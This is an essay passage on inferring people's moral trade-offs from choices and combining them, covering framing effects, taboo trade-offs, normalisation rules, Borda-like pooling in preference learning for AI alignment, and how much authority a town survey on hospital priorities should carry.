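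Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions. The person's own reflection is another possible source. If we assume that their considered view has more authority than their first reaction, we can show them both answers and treat any answer they withdraw as a mistake.

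What we assume about errors can also affect the estimated exchange rates. Suppose that one advantage makes a person choose a patient 95% of the time, and another does so 60% of the time. In the logistic model the gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so the first advantage counts about 7.3 times as much as the second. If we assume instead that the person answers 5% of the questions at random, the gaps become 3.61 and 0.43, and the ratio rises to 8.4. These answers therefore can't support a conclusion that depends on whether the ratio is above 8.

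### Framing effects and refusals to trade

Describing the same choice differently can also change people's answers. In 1981 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked students about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of nobody dying and a two-thirds chance of all 600 dying. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

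On a scale where saving nobody is 0 and saving everyone is 1, most of the first group valued saving 200 people at more than 1/3, and most of the second valued it at less than 1/3. No lottery scale could fit one person who gave both answers. Some people may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", so the descriptions may not have been equivalent. An investigator can check this by stating how many people die and how many survive in each option. If the difference remains, the investigator needs to show people both versions and ask which answer they stand by.

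People can have good reason to answer differently when the wording changes, since a detail such as whether soldiers volunteered may matter morally. Researchers have to make a moral judgement about whether a difference is relevant, and it is better to do so before looking at the answers.

Some people refuse to make a trade. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied taboo trade-offs, which set something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment from 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a boy or spend the million dollars on the hospital's other needs. They disapproved more of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking his time. A respondent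 may therefore refuse to answer a question about money and lives because even considering it seems wrong.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for values that people say they won't trade for anything. People who hold them often say that the amount of harm doesn't matter, so that destroying a small forest is as wrong as destroying a large one. In the data, a protected value, absolute priority, a very high exchange rate and a protest against the question all look the same. Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that people often gave up their absolute position when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. So at least some refusals reflect a strong commitment more than a strict rule.

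The investigator should record a refusal separately from "neither is better" and ask for the reason. Replacing the money with what it would buy also helps. Someone who refuses to compare a life with a million dollars may be willing to choose between an expensive operation for one patient and cheaper treatment for 20 others. Their answer gives an exchange rate between patients. The investigator shouldn't convert that rate into a price for a life and report it as the person's view, because the person explicitly refused to make that comparison.

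### A checklist

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat items** | Ask some questions twice in a session and again days later | Answers agree within sessions but differ between them, which suggests a change of mind |
| **Reverse the order** | Swap the options' positions and the order of the features | The choice follows the position |
| **Hold out pairs** | Keep some randomly chosen pairs out of the fitting | The model predicts much worse than the person repeats their own answers; someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time can't be predicted better than that |
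| **Offer a way not to decide** | Include "neither is better" and, separately, "I refuse to compare these" | People use these options to finish faster, or the weights change when the options are removed |
| **Ask for reasons** | Ask why after some choices, and what the policy as a whole should achieve | The reasons mention past decisions, equal shares or anything else missing from the model |
| **Refit with other errors** | Allow for random answers, a position bias and changes over time | An important exchange rate moves enough to change the conclusion |

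## Combining people's metrics and judging their authority

Public decisions affect many people, so an investigator who has inferred and checked each person's metric may still have to combine the metrics. Suppose one person gives policies A, B and C the values 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 2. Adding the values selects A, with 10 points against 7 for B and 2 for C. But on an interval scale, we can multiply the second person's values by any positive number without losing information. If we multiply them by 5, B wins with 11 points against 10 for each of the others. If we multiply them by 10, C wins with 20. The multiplier sets how much the second person's values count relative to the first's, and neither person's answers determine it.

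### Giving each scale the same range or variance

The simplest remedy is to rescale each person's values so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The first person's values become 1, 0.6 and 0, and the second person's become 0, 0.5 and 1. B then wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 for each of the others. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. One reason to use it, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that people can't outweigh everyone else by reporting enormous numbers.

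Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They may want every plausible theory to influence their decision, but the theories' scales share no unit. Lockhart compared the rule to counting every voter equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss Andrew Sepielli's objection that the rule is arbitrary, since we could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Sen had made the same kind of objection to the rule for combining people's values, since we could instead give each person's worst option 0 and make their values add up to 1. In the example, B would still win under that method, but C would come second instead of tying with A.

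MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation. B wins again in the example, but the two rules can differ a lot. Suppose one person divides 100 policies into 50 acceptable ones, all worth 1, and 50 unacceptable ones, all worth 0. Another rates one policy 1, one 0 and the remaining 98 very close to 0.5. Both ranges are 1, but the first person dominates most decisions because the second person's values for most policies hardly differ. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so equalising them makes the second person's values count about seven times as much relative to the first person's.

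In an extreme example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are scaled to have equal ranges, one lie on the second theory is as bad as those 10 billion lives on the first. The scaling therefore implies that this person shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their own family.

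One of their two arguments for equal variance starts from a flat scale, which gives every option the same value and so has no influence on the total. The further a scale is from flat, the more influence it has. If we treat the values as coordinates, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. In the other argument, which they find more convincing, a theory's influence is how much decisions would improve by its standards if its weight were slightly larger. Equal variance is again the only rule that gives every theory the same influence.

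The results of both rules depend on which options the investigator includes. Suppose we add a policy D, which the first person values at 5 and the second at −2. Both think D is worse than B, but adding it doubles the second person's range, which halves the weight of their opinions about the other policies. A now beats B by 1.5 points to 1.35. A also wins under the rule that equalises variance. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such inferior options affects the rule based on ranges.

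Splitting one option into two almost identical ones also changes the variance, though not the range. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count as much as the original. This works only if we have a way to decide how large each option is.

The argument from equal influence seems stronger for people than for theories, since one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. However, the second person may be almost indifferent between A, B and C, while the first thinks C would be a disaster. Rescaling their metrics to have equal ranges or equal variances hides this difference. MacAskill and colleagues recommend their rule only where there is no fact about how two scales compare, and it is much less obvious that there is no such fact about two people's scales.

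### Looking for a shared unit

We could avoid these choices if some anchor had the same value for everyone. Saving a life may not work as that anchor, as an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows. Suppose one person values every year of life equally, while another gives priority to people who have lived less and values a life of n years at √n. Saving a 16-year-old who would then live nine more years is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the first scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second. If we treat these values as equal, one unit of the second scale is worth 9 units of the first. For a 64-year-old who would also gain nine years, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so one unit of the second scale is worth about 17 of the first. The exchange rate between the two scales therefore depends on whose life we choose as the anchor.

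Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set a stricter condition for a shared unit. Adding t units of some good must raise everyone's value by t, whatever else the situation contains. Money would qualify if an extra dollar always raised each person's value by 1. Some groups of people have no such unit. Others have several, and different units generally lead to different totals.

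Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, several well-known rules for combining their preferences differ only in the shared unit they use. These include Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule, which adds up the logarithms of people's gains. We need further economic or moral reasons to choose a unit. For example, measuring everything in dollars gives people who care little about money more influence on the total, because their dollar values for everything else are large.

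### Fitting one model to everyone's answers

Researchers often seem to avoid the problem of units by fitting a single model to everyone's answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that a Bradley-Terry model fitted this way ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an option wins against the others. This result assumes that every pair of options appears equally often and that the model can give each option any score. It holds because the best-fitting scores reproduce each option's overall share of wins, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share.

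The Borda count is also an old voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the example of A, B and C, all three policies tie with two points each.

A pooled model therefore does compare people's preferences, using places in a ranking as the unit. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) quotes the economist Eric Maskin's remark that if one person ranks x two places above y, two people who each rank y one place above x exactly cancel that preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same thing by saying that the model in effect replaces each of a person's values with its percentile among all that person's values, and then takes the average.

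Percentiles can hide how much is at stake for a minority. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college and asks customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20 each gain 10. Including it produces a net gain of 120 points, but 80 of the 100 students prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

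Pooling ranks options in the same order as their average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, without such assumptions, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

The Borda count also depends on how the investigator divides up the options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that will kill five people. You can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. To apply their example to a survey, suppose that 100 people rank the options as follows:

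| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | Switch, push, nothing |
| 30 | Nothing first, the other two tied |
| 30 | Nothing, switch, push |

Suppose an option gains a point each time a person ranks another option below it and loses a point each time a person ranks one above it. The switch then wins with 50 points, against 40 for doing nothing. If the switch can go left or right, and everyone finds these equally good, doing nothing scores 60 and each direction scores 50. Doing nothing now wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

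People can also influence a pooled model by misreporting their opinions. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two people rank them B, A, C. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is the worst option, B wins by 7 points to 6.

### When a pooled model contradicts everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimous judgements, but a pooled model may not if its scores must be weighted sums of features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under this restriction, the Bradley-Terry model and a broad class of similar methods will sometimes rank B above A even though everyone prefers A. These methods can also contradict the majority when a different weighted sum would agree with it about every pair.

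Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one person. We can fill it in with numbers. Suppose someone gives efficiency a weight of 0.1 and fairness a weight of 1, and judges these policies:

| Policy | Efficiency | Fairness | Value to this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
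| **C** | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The person prefers C to B. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. A is far from B and C in efficiency, while B and C are almost identical, so the model fits best when it gets the comparisons with A right by a wide margin. The best weights are about 1 for efficiency and 0.004 for fairness, which put C below B.

In a survey of many people, disagreement limits the weights in a similar way, because large weights would make one side's answers seem extremely unlikely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of a fixed size. A weighted sum does respect unanimity if the compared options always differ by the same amount, the differences are spread evenly over all directions, and some further assumptions hold, but it can still contradict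 the majority.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that counts how many other options each option beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the option with the most wins among those that a weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous judgement. The rule respects both unanimity and majorities, but it assumes that each person's ranking fits a weighted sum.

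Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and add a small correction to each option's score. Nobody can know the right correction for an option outside the survey, so only the weights are useful for new cases. On one set of real answers, weights fitted by their method contradicted unanimous or majority judgements about 16% less often than weights from an ordinary pooled model.

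Fitting a separate scale to each person prevents the failure of unanimity. If every person's scale puts C above B, then any sum of those scales with positive multipliers does too. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes this as an advantage of equalising the variance. But each person has to answer enough questions to determine their own scale.

### What a few answers from each person reveal

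Much shorter surveys can be enough if we only want to describe the population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person values options by a weighted sum of features and that the investigator can ask about differences in any direction. Each person answers one randomly chosen question, and we can represent the answer as a fixed-length arrow from the rejected option to the preferred one. The arrows a person could produce are spread evenly around the direction of that person's weights, so on average they point in that direction. Averaging everyone's arrows gives the population's average weights, apart from a known constant factor. These weights are all we need to find the option with the highest total value.

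One comparison from each person can't show how much people disagree. If half of a population has certain weights and the other half has the opposite weights, every comparison will split them evenly, whether they disagree about liberty or about religion. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases, because in a population divided over liberty, someone's answer to one question about liberty helps predict their answer to another. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. They also prove that one question about whether the person strongly prefers one option is enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". A government could use this distribution to avoid policies that are good on average but terrible for some people.

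These results rely on stronger assumptions than the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, so they don't contradict it. One assumption is that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. This also normalises people's scales, and it treats someone who cares passionately about every issue like someone who hardly cares about any.

### Distances between moral systems

If a population is divided into opposing camps, its average weights may not describe anyone in it. In *Social choice using moral metrics*, Kenneth Halpern (2021) measures how far apart people's moral systems are. Halpern treats a moral system as a black box that gives the probability of each response to each situation. To calculate the distance between two systems, we also need to know how common each situation is and how much the possible responses differ.

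A simple distance of this kind is the average difference between two people's probabilities. Suppose one person would lie to protect a friend with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4, while both would always report a murder. If the two situations are equally common, the distance between them is 0.25. If the first makes up 90% of cases, the distance is 0.45.

Probabilities mean the same thing for everyone, so we don't have to rescale them. But we still have to make moral choices, such as whether refusing to answer a question is closer to lying or to telling the truth. People who respond in the same way for opposite reasons are also at distance zero from each other.

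Halpern suggests using such distances to diagnose problems in existing methods of collective choice and to design new ones. For example, an investigator could check whether the moral views in a town form one cluster or several before deciding whether to average them. If there are several, it may be better to look for policies that people in every cluster can accept.

### What authority the result has

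People who measure moral judgements often have a practical use in mind. Thurstone mentioned that we are supposed to punish offences more or less according to their seriousness, but he measured only how serious students judged them to be. Whether such a scale should affect sentencing is a separate question, and it matters most when we have reason to think the public is wrong.

Suppose a hospital asks a town's residents who should get a scarce treatment, and everyone's answers are stable and consistent. A tenth of the residents belong to a religious minority, and their answers give all patients equal weight. Everyone else's answers imply that a patient from the minority counts for two-thirds as much as any other patient. If we average the weights, a patient from the minority counts for 0.7 times as much as any other patient. Giving each resident equal influence doesn't prevent this, because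 most residents share the bias. If the hospital always treats the patient with the higher score, it will never choose a patient from the minority over an otherwise equal patient from outside it.

On the most cautious view, the metric only describes what the town's residents think. It could help measure prejudice or predict which decisions will be unpopular, but it would give the hospital no reason to treat anyone differently. The weakness of this view is that the metric would also give no help with harder questions, such as how much waiting time should count against years of life. The residents' views on those questions may well be worth considering.

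John Rawls's work suggests a way to treat such judgements as evidence. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for principles that would account for the considered judgements of competent people. These are judgements that people make carefully and confidently, when they have nothing to gain from the answer. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes how we can go back and forth between such judgements and general principles, revising either until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

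The two-thirds weight would probably not survive this process. Most of the people who hold it would gain from it by moving ahead in the queue. It also conflicts with the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, which Rawls gave as an example of a judgement we are especially confident about. The residents' weight for waiting time might survive. But a thoroughly prejudiced town could reach an equilibrium by adopting prejudiced principles, so we should have more confidence in the result if the residents have had to answer objections from the minority and from outsiders.

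Some philosophers go further and hold that moral facts consist in what a group of idealised advisors would prefer. *Aggregating moral preferences* examines what the facts would be if those advisors still disagreed. We would then again have to choose a way to combine preferences.

The metric could also matter because the decision belongs to the public, whether or not the public is right. Residents pay for the hospital and live with its rules, and doctors have no special authority to impose their own morality. But a survey gives weaker support than a vote after public debate, since respondents may not have heard from the people their answers affect. More importantly, the majority's right to decide seems to depend on the equal standing of all citizens, which the two-thirds weight denies. Legitimacy may therefore be a reason to follow the residents on waiting time, but not on religion.

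Even this requires someone to decide which questions the public may settle. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgements only shifts the moral choices to deciding who has standing, how to measure people's views and which rule to use. If the hospital leaves religion out of its survey, it has made a moral decision before anyone answers. That decision seems right, but the hospital can't derive it from the metric.

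The prejudice behind one weight may have affected the others, and a sceptic might conclude that the hospital should therefore ignore the survey altogether. If patients from the minority mostly live in one district or tend to have large families, the weights for district or dependants may reflect the same prejudice, even if the survey never mentions religion. The hospital could check by showing some residents the same patients with their religions swapped and seeing whether the weights for other features change.

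But the sceptic also relies on a moral judgement, that religion has no bearing on a patient's claim to treatment. Without that judgement, the sceptic could call the two-thirds weight unusual but not biased. If we can trust that judgement after reflection, we can presumably trust some others. The example is therefore a better reason to reject particular answers than to reject all of them.

Treating the metric as evidence seems to handle the example better than the other positions do. The hospital can learn from residents' views on waiting time and still reject their views on religion. Legitimacy is a further reason to consult residents on questions that reflection leaves open.

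### Revising judgements after seeing the metric

Suppose the hospital shows a resident the two-thirds weight inferred from their own answers, and the resident is horrified. They can legitimately change their answers. Rawls explained why by contrasting ethics with astronomy. We can't change the orbits of the planets if we dislike the theory that describes them, but we may want to change our moral judgements once we see the principles behind them.

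Whether to revise the metric or the judgements depends on why they conflict. The metric has no authority of its own over the resident's judgements, because the investigator derived it from them with the help of a model. Suppose the resident looks at their answers again and explains that they chose certain patients because those patients had been waiting longer, which the model ignored. The investigator should then revise the metric by adding waiting time to the model and fitting it again. If the resident finds no reason for their choices except the patients' religion, and doesn't think religion should count, the resident should revise the judgements.

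The decision is harder when the resident stands by both their answers and their objection. They may think it absurd that one dependant should count as much as five years of life, but still endorse every choice that led to this rate. They may be reacting to how the number sounds, or they may have judged each case too narrowly to notice how often patients without children would lose. Showing them what the rate would mean for a whole waiting list, including who would die, would help them decide whether to give up the answers or the objection.

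A sincere revision may not change how someone decides. The investigator can test this a few weeks later with new pairs of patients, mentioning religion only as one detail among many. If the resident still favours the majority, the original weight still accurately describes their choices, but their rejection of it is a good reason for the hospital not to use it.

The resident's approval isn't enough to show that a revised metric is accurate, since people tend to like descriptions of their values that they have helped to write. Someone who knows how the hospital will use the weights may also exaggerate their views to influence the result. So it makes sense to keep both versions and record the reason for each change. The original weights show how the town's residents treat the minority, while the revised ones, with the reasons for them, are better evidence of what the hospital's rules should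 be.
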